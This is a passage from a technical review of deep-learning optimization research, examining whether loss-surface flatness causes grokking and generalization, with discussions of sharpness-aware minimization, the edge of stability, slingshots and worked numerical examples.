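Here W is the matrix of last-layer weights, u is the list of activations that feed it, and p is the list of probabilities the network gives to the possible answers. The last factor measures the network's uncertainty. It is zero if the network puts all its probability on one answer, and it reaches its maximum of 1 − 1/K if the network spreads its probability evenly over all K answers.

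Like the Hessian, this bound falls as a network becomes more confident. If a network with two possible answers has its last-layer weights scaled up fivefold, raising its margin from 2 to 10, ‖W‖² grows 25-fold but the uncertainty shrinks about 2,300-fold, so the bound falls by a factor of more than 90. Han and colleagues use this effect to prove a result about neural collapse, a state in which all training examples of a class produce the same last-layer activations and the classes are equally spaced. In a collapsed network, relative flatness falls exponentially as the last-layer weights grow, even though the activations don't change.

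Han and colleagues measured flatness on modular arithmetic but did not manipulate it. They trained a two-layer transformer on half of the table for a million steps, with three seeds. Relative flatness (lower values mean flatter solutions) stayed high while the network memorized and dropped sharply when held-out accuracy began to rise. Their measure of neural collapse had already started to fall during memorization. They write that flatness emerges alongside generalization and never before it, so by their own account it gives no advance warning.

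They also tested whether generalization needs neural collapse by adding a penalty that kept an image classifier's classes from clustering. Held-out accuracy and relative flatness did not change, which is good evidence that it does not. An intervention can rule out a cause in this way when it changes one quantity and leaves the others alone.

### Rewarding sharp solutions

To test flatness itself, Han and colleagues rewarded sharp solutions by subtracting a multiple of the upper bound from the training loss. They used tasks where networks normally generalize without a long delay: classifying photographs into 10 classes (CIFAR-10) or 100 classes (ImageNet-100), and predicting the ratings of sentences from film reviews on a five-point scale (SST-5). For SST-5, they fine-tuned two small pretrained language models.

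| Data | Network | Held-out accuracy, ordinary training | Held-out accuracy, sharpness rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 78% | 60% |
| ImageNet-100 | small vision transformer | 42% | 38% |
| SST-5 | TinyBERT | 44% | 38% |
| SST-5 | DistilGPT2 | 45% | 37% |

Training accuracy approached 100% in all of these runs, and the pattern held across three seeds. Han and colleagues then removed the reward partway through training. On CIFAR-10, relative flatness fell from 2,210 just before the removal to 1.91 at the end of training, and held-out accuracy rose to 78%. On ImageNet-100, relative flatness fell from 22,213 to 313, and held-out accuracy also recovered. The researchers interpret the late rise in accuracy as grokking induced by controlling flatness.

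The values before the removal show how the reward changed the networks. To keep training stable, Han and colleagues rescaled the last-layer activations to length 1 and capped the norm of the last-layer weights at 50 for CIFAR-10 and 150 for ImageNet-100. The bound therefore cannot exceed 50² × 0.9 = 2,250 for CIFAR-10 or 150² × 0.99 = 22,275 for ImageNet-100. This calculation is not in the paper, but the reported values are within 2% of these limits. The last-layer weights must therefore have been at or near their cap, and the networks must have spread their probability almost evenly over the possible answers while still ranking the right answer first on nearly every training example. Han and colleagues softened the probabilities before computing the bound, so the actual predictions were somewhat more confident. The reward thus made the networks sharper by giving them large last-layer weights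 and very little confidence. Either change could lower held-out accuracy even if curvature had no effect.

Varying the cap changed the accuracy on CIFAR-10 as one would expect if the reward did the damage:

| Cap on the last-layer norm | Largest possible value of the bound | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 360 | about 75% |
| 50 | 2,250 | about 60% |
| 100 | 9,000 | about 50% |

With a cap of 100, the network had not finished fitting its training data, and with larger caps, training collapsed. The trend does not separate the effects of sharpness and weight size, because raising the cap increases both.

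In another run, with the reward ten times weaker and the cap at 50, relative flatness stayed high, which indicates a sharp solution, but held-out accuracy was only slightly below 78%. Han and colleagues acknowledge that a moderate reward can lead to sharp minima without much loss of accuracy. If so, flatness is not strictly necessary for good held-out accuracy, and the evidence supports only the claim that very sharp solutions of this kind are less accurate.

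The recovery is also hard to attribute to flatness. When Han and colleagues removed the reward on CIFAR-10, they also raised the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.1, began to lower it on a schedule, introduced weight decay and stopped rescaling the activations. Removing only the reward would have been a cleaner test. They say they made the other changes to help the network escape its sharp minimum, which suggests that removing the reward may not have been enough.

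### A measure that changes when the network does not

Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, shows that the upper bound can also differ greatly between networks that make identical predictions. Adding the same vector to the last-layer weights of every output shifts all the outputs by the same amount. This leaves the probabilities and the exact relative flatness unchanged, but the bound can grow without limit.

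Opazo tested whether this matters for training, using 45 pairs of networks on arithmetic and image tasks. The two networks in each pair made the same predictions, but one had a bound 100 times higher. After a single training step with Han and colleagues' reward, their predictions differed in every pair. When Opazo first subtracted the average weight vector from each output's weights, the predictions still matched after the step. In five ordinarily trained image classifiers, the uncorrected bound started only 10–12% above the corrected one, and weight decay narrowed the gap, so the defect is probably small in networks that nobody has shifted on purpose. Even the corrected bound was over 100 times the exact relative flatness on modular addition, so raising the bound is a rather indirect way to raise relative flatness.

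Opazo also repeated the long training runs. On CIFAR-10, the reward lowered held-out accuracy by 10.6 percentage points on average, and accuracy rose by 11.9 points after the reward was removed, so the main effect replicated. The resemblance to grokking did not replicate consistently. In three of the five runs, the network memorized without falling the required ten points behind ordinary training, and in the other two it fell behind without memorizing.

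Opazo tested the reward on modular addition, which Han and colleagues had not done, and looked for a delay in generalization of at least 3,000 steps. None of the rewarded runs that generalized showed such a delay, but three had not generalized by step 100,000. Those three might have generalized much later or never. Opazo concludes that the experiments leave open whether exact relative flatness is necessary.

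### Sharpness-aware minimization on modular addition

Harwani went in the other direction and made solutions flatter, using the method from *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2020). Each SAM step computes two gradients:

1. Compute the gradient g at the current weights w, and move uphill by a distance ρ to the point w + ρg/‖g‖. This point approximates the worst loss within radius ρ.
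2. Compute the gradient at that point, but apply the resulting update to the original weights w.

In a steep valley the second gradient is much larger than the first, so SAM pushes harder against sharp directions than ordinary training does.

Harwani trained one-layer and two-layer transformers, with about 227,000 and 427,000 weights, on addition modulo 97 and modulo 113. Training used 30% of the pairs, all of them at every step, with cross-entropy loss and AdamW. Harwani compared no regularization, weight decay alone, SAM alone, and SAM with weight decay, using five seeds for each combination of network and modulus. The SAM conditions were repeated with nine values of ρ between 0.01 and 1.25, for 400 runs in total. A run counted as generalizing when training and held-out accuracy both passed 99%.

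None of the 180 runs with SAM alone generalized, and neither did the 20 runs without regularization. Of the 200 runs with weight decay, with or without SAM, 99% generalized. The table gives examples for addition modulo 113, using the largest radius for SAM alone and the radius at which runs generalized fastest for SAM with weight decay.

| Layers | Training | Runs that generalized | Final held-out accuracy | Final sharpness | Bound on relative flatness |
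|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no regularization | 0 of 5 | 31% | 0.002 | 48 |
| 1 | SAM, ρ = 1.25 | 0 of 5 | 42% | 0.00001 | 0.1 |
| 1 | weight decay | 5 of 5 | 100% | 0.055 | 9 |
| 1 | SAM, ρ = 1, and weight decay | 5 of 5 | 99.9% | 1.3 | 2,070 |
| 2 | no regularization | 0 of 5 | 31% | 7.0 | 12,300 |
| 2 | SAM, ρ = 1.25 | 0 of 5 | 30% | 0.12 | 75 |
| 2 | weight decay | 5 of 5 | 88% | 59,100 | 6,440,000 |
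| 2 | SAM, ρ = 0.2, and weight decay | 5 of 5 | 100% | 5.1 | 1,680 |

SAM alone found the flattest solutions in every setting, by either measure, but those solutions memorized the training data. This is strong evidence that flatness is not enough for grokking on this task, at least within the training time Harwani allowed.

The memorizing networks still answered about 30% of the held-out pairs correctly, when chance is about 1%. The training set contained 30% of all pairs, so a network that had memorized it and learned only that a + b = b + a would score about 30% if the held-out set contained mirror images of training pairs. This explanation is a guess, because according to Harwani the split was over unordered pairs, which should exclude mirror images. If it is right, the networks were not pure lookup tables.

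### What the sharpness figures leave out

The final sharpness also depends on confidence. Weight decay limits how confident a network becomes, so the networks trained without it could have become flat just by growing more confident. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) likewise found, mostly in transformers, that sharpness correlated more with training settings such as the learning rate than with generalization.

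SAM may even speed up the growth of confidence. For example, if the classifier whose single weight is also its margin has a margin of 2, and ρ is 1, SAM computes its gradient at margin 1, where the gradient is 0.27, instead of at margin 2, where it is 0.12. With plain gradient descent as the base optimizer, the margin then grows more than twice as fast as it would without SAM, and the curvature shrinks sooner, with no change in the network's answers. This could explain some of the extra flatness from SAM alone. Harwani similarly criticizes the measure of Han and colleagues because it changes with confidence, and prefers the largest Hessian eigenvalue. With cross-entropy loss, that eigenvalue also changes with confidence.

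The same confound weakens the evidence that generalization doesn't require flatness. In one-layer networks at p = 113, weight decay found solutions that generalized but were about 26 times as sharp as those of unregularized memorizers. They were also probably less confident, so the order might reverse at equal training loss. The very sharp two-layer solutions are also weak counterexamples. All five runs with weight decay alone passed 99% held-out accuracy at some point, but they averaged 88% at the final checkpoint, so some had lost accuracy by the time Harwani measured sharpness. Those measurements used three seeds, and the spread between seeds was often as large as the average. The best counterexamples are the runs with SAM and weight decay, which ended at nearly perfect accuracy with a relative-flatness bound in the thousands, well above the 48 of the one-layer memorizers.

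### Why SAM with weight decay was faster

SAM did help networks that were already going to generalize. For the one-layer network on addition modulo 97, adding SAM with ρ = 1 to weight decay cut the time to generalize from about 11,200 epochs to about 2,800, a 4-fold speed-up. The best speed-up for the one-layer network modulo 113 was 3.4-fold. For the two-layer networks it was only 2-fold modulo 113 and 1.6-fold modulo 97, and at one small radius SAM made training slightly slower. SAM computes two gradients per step, so it saved no compute on the two-layer networks.

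Harwani attributes the speed-up to flatness. The speed-up grew with ρ up to a point and then shrank, and Harwani argues that sharpness stopped falling at about the same radius because the approximation behind SAM breaks down over long distances. The flatness explanation fits the two-layer networks fairly well. In the one-layer networks, though, SAM with weight decay usually reached sharper solutions than weight decay alone, by a factor of 23 in the table's example. If flatness explains the faster transition, it must be flatness during training, but Harwani measured only the final checkpoint.

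Differences in weight norm could also explain the result. Harwani reports sharpness both raw and divided by the squared weight norm, and the ratio of the two figures is a weighted average of the squared norm over the seeds. For one-layer networks trained on arithmetic modulo 113, this average is about 4,700 with no regularization, 4,400 with weight decay alone and 1,000 with weight decay and SAM at ρ = 1. SAM may thus let weight decay shrink the weights further. Khanh and colleagues found that the delay before grokking grows exponentially with the norm, so a smaller norm could shorten the delay even if flatness has no effect. To separate the two effects, one could run SAM while rescaling the weights throughout training to match the norm in the run with weight decay alone.

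Harwani also found speed-ups on image and text tasks, again by adding SAM to training that already generalized, with three seeds per setting. Harwani acknowledges that these tasks cannot separate the causes. Some of the accuracy thresholds for generalization were also low, such as 54% on film reviews with two possible labels.

### Two networks with the same trace

Harwani supports the experiments with a small network for which one can calculate everything. Each input x is a list of d numbers, each +1 or −1, and the correct output is the product of the first two. The network sums its hidden units, each of the form a × max(0, w·x + b). Training uses squared error, so confidence plays no part.

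The memorizing solution has one unit for each training example xᵢ with answer yᵢ. The unit's weights are w = r·xᵢ, b = −r(d − 1) and a = yᵢ/r, where r is a positive scale. On xᵢ, w·x + b equals rd − r(d − 1) = r, so the unit outputs yᵢ. Any other input differs from xᵢ in at least one place, which makes w·x + b at most −r and switches the unit off. The network therefore fits every training example and outputs zero for everything else.

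The generalizing solution has one unit for each pattern of the first C numbers, with C at least 2. Each unit's incoming weights are r times its pattern on those C numbers and zero on the rest. Its bias b is −r(C − 1), and its output weight a is the product of the pattern's first two numbers, divided by r. Exactly one unit is active on any input, and the network's answer is always right.

Harwani proves that these two solutions have equal Hessian traces. At a perfect fit with squared error, the trace is the average squared length of the output's gradient over the training examples. In both networks, each example activates a single unit, whose output weight contributes r² to the squared length and whose incoming weights and bias contribute (d + 1)/r². The trace is therefore r² + (d + 1)/r² in both cases. Harwani also proves that the generalizing solution has the smaller norm if there are enough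 training examples, so weight decay favours it.

The following example goes beyond the paper, but every number follows from its construction. Let d = 10, C = 2 and r = 1. The training set has 200 of the 1,024 possible inputs, with 50 for each pattern of the first two numbers. Within each group of 50, the other eight numbers are as balanced as possible.

| | Memorizing solution | Generalizing solution |
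|---|---|---|
| Hidden units | 200 | 4 |
| Inputs answered correctly | 200 of 1,024 | all 1,024 |
| Hessian trace | 12 | 12 |
| Sharpness | 0.06 | about 1 |
| Hessian rank | 200 | 36 |
| LLC | 100 | 18 |
| Squared norm | 18,400 | 16 |

In the memorizing network, no two examples share a unit, so the Hessian has 200 equal eigenvalues of 12/200 = 0.06. In the generalizing network, 50 examples share each unit, and their gradients agree in four entries: the output weight, the bias and the two informative incoming weights. This agreement concentrates the curvature, so each unit gives one eigenvalue of about 1 and eight of about 0.25. The two Hessians have the same trace, but the generalizing solution is about 17 times as sharp as the memorizing one, measured by the largest eigenvalue. Choosing the less sharp solution would therefore select the memorizing network.

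The LLC identifies the right solution. Neither solution has any quartic directions, so the LLC is exactly half the Hessian's rank. The rank would have worked equally well here, and the LLC's advantage therefore comes from counting curved directions, not from anything the Hessian misses.

An estimate of the LLC could lose this advantage if the spring strength γ is large. With Watanabe's setting of β, nβ is about 38 for 200 examples. If γ is 1, the formula for a quadratic basin then gives 69 for the memorizing network and 16 for the generalizing one. If γ is 100, it gives 2.2 and 1.9, because a strong spring makes the estimate roughly proportional to the trace, which is the same for both networks.

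### A window in which SAM leaves and gradient descent stays

Harwani's third result, which adapts a stability criterion from *A Unified Stability Analysis of SAM vs SGD* (2025), is meant to explain the speed-up. Gradient descent with learning rate η stays near a perfect fit only if every curvature h there is below 2/η. Under an approximation, SAM behaves as if the curvature were h(1 + ch), where c is proportional to ρ, so its limit is lower. With η = 0.1 and c = 0.1, the largest stable curvature is 20 for gradient descent and 10 for SAM. If a memorizing solution's largest curvature is between these limits, the weights stay near it under gradient descent but leave it under SAM.

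Harwani argues that weight decay brings the memorizing network into this window and that SAM then drives it out sooner. The numbers in the worked example make this less convincing. The memorizing network has a sharpness between 10 and 20 when r is between about 0.05 and 0.07. At the same r, the generalizing network has a sharpness between about 136 and 273, so it is unstable under both methods. A network that leaves the memorizing solution might end up at a larger r, where the generalizing network is stable, but the theorem does not show that it will.

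The second difficulty is that the memorizing network has a high norm in this window. As r shrinks, the output weights 1/r grow, and the squared norm in the window is between about 36,000 and 73,000, compared with 18,400 at r = 1. If weight decay changed only r, r would settle near 0.32, where the norm is smallest and the sharpness is about 0.53. SAM would be unstable there only if c were above about 71. Such values are possible, because in an actual SAM step c is ρ divided by the length of the gradient, which becomes very small near a perfect fit. But c then varies, whereas the theorem assumes it is constant, and SAM with a fixed radius also overshoots generalizing solutions.

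*A Unified Stability Analysis of SAM vs SGD* is more favourable to SAM. It argues that solutions that share features across many examples are more stable when training uses small random batches, and that SAM strengthens the bias toward them. In the worked example, training on the full set at equal r gives the opposite result, because a shared unit adds up the curvature of 50 examples. Harwani's transformers also trained on the full set at each step, so the argument for small batches may not apply to them.

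### When the flattest network generalizes

Harwani's two solutions both have a trace of 12 at r = 1, which falls to 2√11, about 6.6, at r ≈ 1.8. No network of this type that fits the data can have a lower trace. For each example, an active unit adds its squared activation plus 11 times its squared output weight to the trace, and this sum is at least 2√11 times the size of the unit's output. Because the outputs must add up to +1 or −1, the total is at least 2√11. So the flattest possible networks include one that memorizes and one that always answers correctly.

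Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, had already proved this for the same task, also using squared error and measuring sharpness by the trace. They found that the result depends on the network's architecture. In their experiments, networks with biases failed to generalize when trained with SAM alone. For networks without biases, they proved that all the flattest ones generalize, given enough training examples, and SAM alone reached perfect held-out accuracy with 100 training examples and d = 30. With a simplified form of layer normalization, some of the flattest networks memorize, but SAM still found one that generalizes.

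Networks without biases offer the strongest case for flatness causing generalization, and there the proof relies on the size of the weights. Wen and colleagues show that such a network can be among the flattest only if the sum over its units of incoming norm times output weight is small, and this sum limits how complicated a function the network can compute. They also trained the same network with weight decay instead of SAM, and the trace fell as it learned to generalize, although the training did not target curvature.

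## Image classifiers: curvature changes caused by the optimizer

Harwani uses a stability limit to explain why SAM speeds up grokking. Plain gradient descent with learning rate η stays near a perfect fit only if the sharpness there is below 2/η. The same limit affects ordinary training. In image classifiers, sharpness often rises many times over and then levels off at a value set by the learning rate, while the loss keeps falling. What the network has learned need not change when sharpness levels off, so a jump or bend in a curvature curve is weak evidence of a new learning stage.

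### Why sharpness stops at 2/η

Suppose the loss along one direction is ½hw², where h is the curvature and the minimum is at w = 0. The gradient is hw, so a gradient step with learning rate η turns w into (1 − ηh)w. The weight gets closer to the minimum only if 1 − ηh is between −1 and 1, so h must be between 0 and 2/η. For η = 0.01, the upper limit is 200. At a curvature of 190, each step multiplies w by −0.9, so the weight crosses the minimum but lands closer to it. At 210, the factor is −1.1, and after 50 steps the weight is about 117 times as far from the minimum as it was at the start.

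Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, measured how real networks behave near this limit under full-batch gradient descent, which computes every step from all the training examples. Their basic experiment trained a network with two hidden layers of 200 units to classify 5,000 photographs from CIFAR-10. With a very small learning rate, the sharpness rose through almost all of training, which they call progressive sharpening. With larger learning rates, it rose to 2/η and then hovered there or slightly above, a regime they call the edge of stability. The loss spiked soon after the sharpness crossed the limit, then continued to fall unevenly. Other architectures behaved the same way, including a transformer trained on text.

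When Cohen and colleagues trained a standard image classifier with steps small enough to follow an idealized continuous path, its sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. To stay stable along that path, gradient descent would need a learning rate below 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps. With a learning rate of 0.16, for which the stability limit on sharpness is 12.5, the same network reached the same training accuracy in 329 steps. So sharpness during training depended far more on the learning rate than on how well the network had fitted its data. Sharpness rose less in wide networks, in shallow ones and on easy tasks.

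Cohen and colleagues did not know why sharpness rises, or what keeps the weights from diverging once it passes the limit. The two-weight network with loss ½(ab − 1)² suggests what prevents the divergence. If r = ab − 1 is the network's error, one step of gradient descent multiplies a² − b² by exactly 1 − η²r². Large errors therefore make the weights more equal, and on the curve ab = 1, more equal weights mean lower sharpness. For example, when η = 0.1, the limit is 20, and training that starts close to (5, 0.2) has an initial sharpness of about 25. The error grows from 0.1 to about 4, then shrinks toward zero, and the weights settle at a point where the network computes the same function as at (5, 0.2) but the sharpness is about 13.

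In larger networks, progressive sharpening pushes the sharpness back up, and the cycle can repeat. Tuci and colleagues designed their sharpness dimension for this regime, in which the weights never settle. According to *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026), earlier theory explains how training regulates itself near the limit, but not why training reaches that limit from arbitrary starting weights. The paper proposes an explanation based on a quantity defined for each training step.

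*A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (2026) proves that, for certain learning rates and starting weights, the sharpness of a tiny classifier rises at every step until it exceeds 2/η. Two margins start more than 5 away from zero, and the last step before sharpness crosses 2/η brings both within 0.5 of zero. The curvature of the logistic loss with respect to each of those margins, p(1 − p), therefore grows more than 35-fold. Sharpness rises here because the classifier becomes less confident, whereas growing confidence can make a memorizing network look flat.

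With cross-entropy loss, Cohen and colleagues also saw sharpness drop near the end of training, as growing margins flattened the loss. But the largest eigenvalue of the neural tangent kernel, which leaves out the curvature of the loss function, kept rising. A plot of sharpness alone would therefore show a turning point that is absent from the kernel.

### Changing the learning rate or the optimizer

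If the learning rate sets the plateau, changing it should move the plateau. Cohen and colleagues trained with η = 2/200 until the sharpness had settled at about 200, then cut η to 2/300 at step 6,000. The sharpness immediately began to rise and continued until the network was back at the edge of stability, where the limit was now 300. A reader who saw only the sharpness curve might mistake step 6,000 for the start of a new learning phase.

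Momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, also changes the sharpness limit. For η = 0.01 and a momentum of 0.9, Cohen and colleagues' formulas give a limit of 380 for the standard form and about 136 for Nesterov's variant, compared with 200 for plain gradient descent. In their experiments, the sharpness rose to the limit for the method used and levelled off there.

Lee and Lee (2026), in *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, separated the effects of the network and the optimizer more systematically. They trained a small network on CIFAR-10 from the same starting weights with 10 optimizers and learning rates from 0.0000001 up, for 200,000 steps each. They multiplied each learning rate by the total weight the optimizer eventually gives to a single gradient. With a momentum of 0.9 this total is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10, so a learning rate of 0.001 counts as 0.01. After this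 correction, the sharpness curves for all optimizers nearly coincided up to the edge of stability. At the edge, sharpness depended on the optimizer and learning rate and no longer on the network.

The final sharpness changed direction twice as the learning rate increased. At low rates, the network ended flatter than it began, although its loss had barely fallen. At medium rates, it ended sharper. At the highest rates, the limit on sharpness was below the starting value, so progressive sharpening did not occur. A convolutional network and a vision transformer showed the same three regimes, but their curves had different shapes. Lee and Lee did not include adaptive optimizers such as Adam, which most grokking experiments use.

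### Small batches

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes each step from a small random batch, and its full-batch sharpness usually levels off below 2/η. In *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, Andreyev and Beneventano (2024) argue that the 2/η limit applies instead to a quantity they call batch sharpness. Let g be the gradient on one batch and H the Hessian of the loss on the same batch. Batch sharpness is the average of gᵀHg over batches, divided by the average of ‖g‖². In their image-classification experiments, batch sharpness rose to about 2/η and stayed there for every batch size, while full-batch sharpness settled lower for smaller batches.

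They tested this by changing the settings mid-training. Raising the learning rate or shrinking the batch made the loss spike and reduced the full-batch sharpness, even though it was already below both the old and new limits. Lowering the learning rate restarted the sharpening, but the full-batch sharpness ended lower than in a run that used the smaller rate throughout. Full-batch sharpness therefore depends on the run's history as well as its current settings.

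The size of the gap between full-batch sharpness and batch sharpness is less certain. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) reports full-batch sharpness of about 200 with batches of 100 examples, compared with about 208 under full-batch training, where 2/η was 200. Batch sharpness was about 183, lower than full-batch sharpness, whereas Andreyev and Beneventano generally found it higher. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) found that the effect of momentum on the limit depends on the batch size.

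### The break-even point

A year before Cohen and colleagues described the edge of stability, Jastrzębski, Szymczak and colleagues (2020), in *The Break-Even Point on Optimization Trajectories of Deep Neural Networks*, proposed that curvature marks a transition early in ordinary training. In their model, the sharpness λ rises until SGD becomes unstable along the most curved direction. They call the moment when this first happens the break-even point. For a batch of S examples from a large training set, it comes when

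(1 − ηλ)² + η²s²/S = 1

where s is the standard deviation of the curvature along that direction from one example to the next. Without the second term, the condition gives λ = 2/η. Suppose η = 0.1 and s = 50. The sharpness can then reach 20 under full-batch training, about 18.7 with batches of 100 and about 17.1 with batches of 50. Smaller batches and larger learning rates should therefore both lower the highest sharpness of a run.

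Jastrzębski and colleagues trained a simple convolutional network on CIFAR-10. Its sharpness peaked at 26.27 with a learning rate of 0.1 and at 211.17 with a learning rate of 0.01. Both peaks were slightly above the limits 2/η, which are 20 and 200, perhaps because the researchers estimated the Hessian on about 5% of the training set, which tends to make the largest eigenvalue too high. The peak came early, at around 60% training accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 75% on a set of film reviews. In larger networks they mostly measured the covariance of the gradient across examples instead of the Hessian, and its largest eigenvalue was also lower at higher learning rates.

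Later work confirmed that the transition exists but reinterpreted it. Cohen and colleagues credit Jastrzębski and colleagues with having in effect conjectured the edge of stability, but add that the simplified model is not quantitatively accurate outside full-batch training. Andreyev and Beneventano describe the break-even point as the moment when the algorithm becomes unstable, which differs between algorithms on the same loss surface. On this account, the 60% accuracy is just the level the network had reached when its sharpness hit the limit. Reaching the break-even point still affects the rest of the run, because it keeps the weights out of sharper regions, and a large early learning rate often improves generalization. These effects are a reason to study the point, but they do not make it the boundary of a learning stage.

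### Critical learning periods

Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Neural Networks*, linked curvature to a change in how vulnerable a network is to poor training data. In biology, a critical period is a window early in life when poor sensory input does lasting harm. To look for one in an image classifier, they trained it on blurred pictures for 40 or 60 epochs at different points in training, then measured how much final accuracy fell. A follow-up, *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022), produces this severe blur by shrinking images from 32 × 32 pixels to 8 × 8 and enlarging them again, which leaves 64 pixels' worth of detail out of 1,024.

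Achille and colleagues compared this sensitivity with the trace of the Fisher information. The trace is the average squared length of the gradient of an answer's log-probability, taken over examples and over answers drawn at random from the network's own predicted probabilities. With cross-entropy loss, it equals the trace of the Hessian's G part. The trace rose sharply early in training, fell once test accuracy began to level off, and correlated strongly with the sensitivity to blur. They interpret the fall as consolidation, in which the network discards information from its weights. A network trained on blurred images had a larger trace, which they attribute to the network having to memorize labels case by case.

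However, the trace can easily rise and then fall without any stages in learning. In the two-weight classifier with score z = ab, which learns only one thing in the whole run, the growing weights first raise the trace, and growing confidence later shrinks it. If both weights grow together from 0.1, the trace rises from 0.005 to a peak of about 0.45 at a margin of around 1.5, then falls towards zero. Sensitivity to blur also declines during training, so a strong correlation between it and the trace is limited evidence that one explains the other.

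The blur experiments are better evidence for a critical period than the Fisher curve, because they change the data and measure the damage. Jastrzębski and colleagues cite further studies in which regularization early in training affected final accuracy much more than the same regularization later. They suggest looking for a connection between critical periods and the break-even point, but leave it for future work. Achille and colleagues found that stronger weight decay made critical periods longer and less sharply bounded, so the period itself depends on the training settings. The 2022 follow-up also measured information without using curvature, by subtracting the cross-entropy on test images from log₂ 10 bits (about 3.3), the amount needed to name one of ten classes. This kind of measure could show when the change happens without relying on the Hessian.

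### Slingshots and grokking

An optimizer can also cause curvature peaks long after the network has fitted its training data. In *The Slingshot Mechanism* (2022), Thilak, Littwin and colleagues trained a transformer with about 450,000 weights on modular division, using Adam without weight decay. Training accuracy was high by about step 300, but held-out accuracy began to improve only after step 100,000. Once training accuracy was perfect, the last layer's weights went through cycles in which their norm grew quickly, then the training loss spiked, the norm levelled off and the network's internal features changed abruptly. The curvature along the optimizer's step peaked briefly at each of these transitions.

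Thilak and colleagues found slingshots in image classifiers too, including one trained on only 200 photographs from CIFAR-10. They never saw slingshots with SGD, with or without momentum. Their claim that grokking happens almost only at the onset of a slingshot is about arithmetic runs without regularization.

One proposed explanation for slingshots is a stability limit like that of gradient descent. Adam divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients plus a small constant ε, which prevents division by zero. For a simplified version of Adam on a quadratic loss, convergence is guaranteed if the curvature is below 2ε/η, where η is the learning rate. With η = 0.001 and the usual ε of 10⁻⁸, this limit is 0.00002, which a network can easily exceed. Raising ε to 10⁻⁵ increases the limit to 0.02. As predicted, the slingshots then disappeared, and the network did not generalize within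 500,000 steps.

This sweep does not show that grokking needs slingshots, because ε also changes the step size. If a weight's gradient is 10⁻⁸, as may happen after memorization, its step is about 500 times smaller with ε = 10⁻⁵ than with ε = 10⁻⁸. With the larger ε, the network may have moved too slowly to generalize in the time allowed. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) credits Nanda and colleagues with showing that grokking can happen without slingshots.

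More recent work traces the loss spikes to rounding. In the 32-bit arithmetic common in training, adding a number to one roughly 17 million times as large leaves the larger number unchanged. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (2026) explains that this happens when computing the cross-entropy loss once the margin exceeds about 16.6. The gradient for the correct answer then rounds to zero, while the gradients for the wrong answers stay positive. *Grokking or Glitching?* (2026) reports that the correct answer's gradient later suddenly reappears, and that the spikes disappear in 64-bit arithmetic.

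*A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* also tests whether removing the spikes prevents generalization. Correcting the loss formula removed the spikes, and networks grokked faster on all five seeds. In a network without weight decay or layer normalization, trained on a² + b² modulo 97, a single spike cut held-out accuracy from 61% to 23%, while the same network with the corrected loss rose to 85%. So slingshots are not necessary for grokking, and in these runs they hurt generalization.

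*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* suggests that slingshots can still lead to generalization by moving the weights away from a state in which rounding has wiped out the gradients and stopped learning. This would reconcile most of the results, but the paper leaves the mechanism as an open question. Either way, a curvature peak near a jump in held-out accuracy may come from the number format, and repeating the run in 64-bit arithmetic is a simple test.

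### When SGD prefers sharper solutions

The limit 2/η caps the sharpness but does not determine whether training moves towards flatter or sharper solutions below the cap. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (Xu, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) solves a model in which either can happen. (Yizhou Xu, the first author, is not the Xu who studied order-dependence.) The model is a deep linear network that learns to predict several outputs from noisy labels, and the sharpness measure is the Hessian trace. The analysis builds on earlier work showing that SGD with a small learning rate behaves as if it minimized the loss plus a penalty on the squared length of the batch gradients. Among solutions with equal loss, SGD therefore favours those whose gradients vary least between batches. These are the flattest solutions only if the label noise is equally strong in every output.

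In the smallest case, a two-layer linear network has to copy two independent inputs of variance 1 to two outputs. The labels for the first output have noise with a standard deviation of 1. The table gives the trace of the solution that SGD selects for several noise levels in the second output. I computed these values from the formula of Xu and colleagues.

| Noise in the second output | Trace of SGD's solution | Trace of the flattest solution |
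|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 9.5 | 8 |
| 10 | 18.7 | 8 |
| 100 | 145.7 | 8 |

Label noise perturbs each output weight in proportion to the size of the hidden signal that feeds it. SGD can therefore reduce the total fluctuation by shrinking the hidden signal for the clean output and enlarging its output weight to compensate. As in the move from (1, 1) to (4, ¼) in the two-weight network, the predictions stay the same and the curvature rises.

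The selected trace doesn't depend on the starting weights. With the same data and optimizer, a run sharpens if it starts flatter than the selected solution and flattens if it starts sharper, so a trend in the trace may reflect little more than the initialization. Rescaling the labels can also turn sharpening into flattening.

Xu and colleagues tested the main prediction in ordinary feed-forward networks, recurrent networks and transformers, and found sharper solutions as the label noise became more unequal. In the linear network, switching from SGD to full-batch gradient descent mid-training stopped the sharpening, which ties the sharpening to the random batches. They suggest the effect could help explain sharpening in language models, because common words like "the" are much easier to predict than nouns and verbs. The theory covers only small learning rates, and they acknowledge that it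 cannot explain the edge of stability. It also requires errors that the network cannot remove, so it may matter less in grokking experiments where the network fits every label almost exactly.

### Controls for a phase claim

Before claiming that a curvature change marks a learning phase, researchers should show that it persists when the learning rate η changes. Training at three or more constant rates and plotting sharpness times η would show whether the curve levels off at 2, the stability limit for plain full-batch gradient descent. Plotting the curves against η times the number of steps also helps. For some networks, Cohen and colleagues found that sharpness curves at different rates coincide on this axis until each reaches its own limit. A bend caused by the limit will come at a different point for each rate, while a bend tied to learning should stay close to the change in behaviour at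 every rate, even if both shift.

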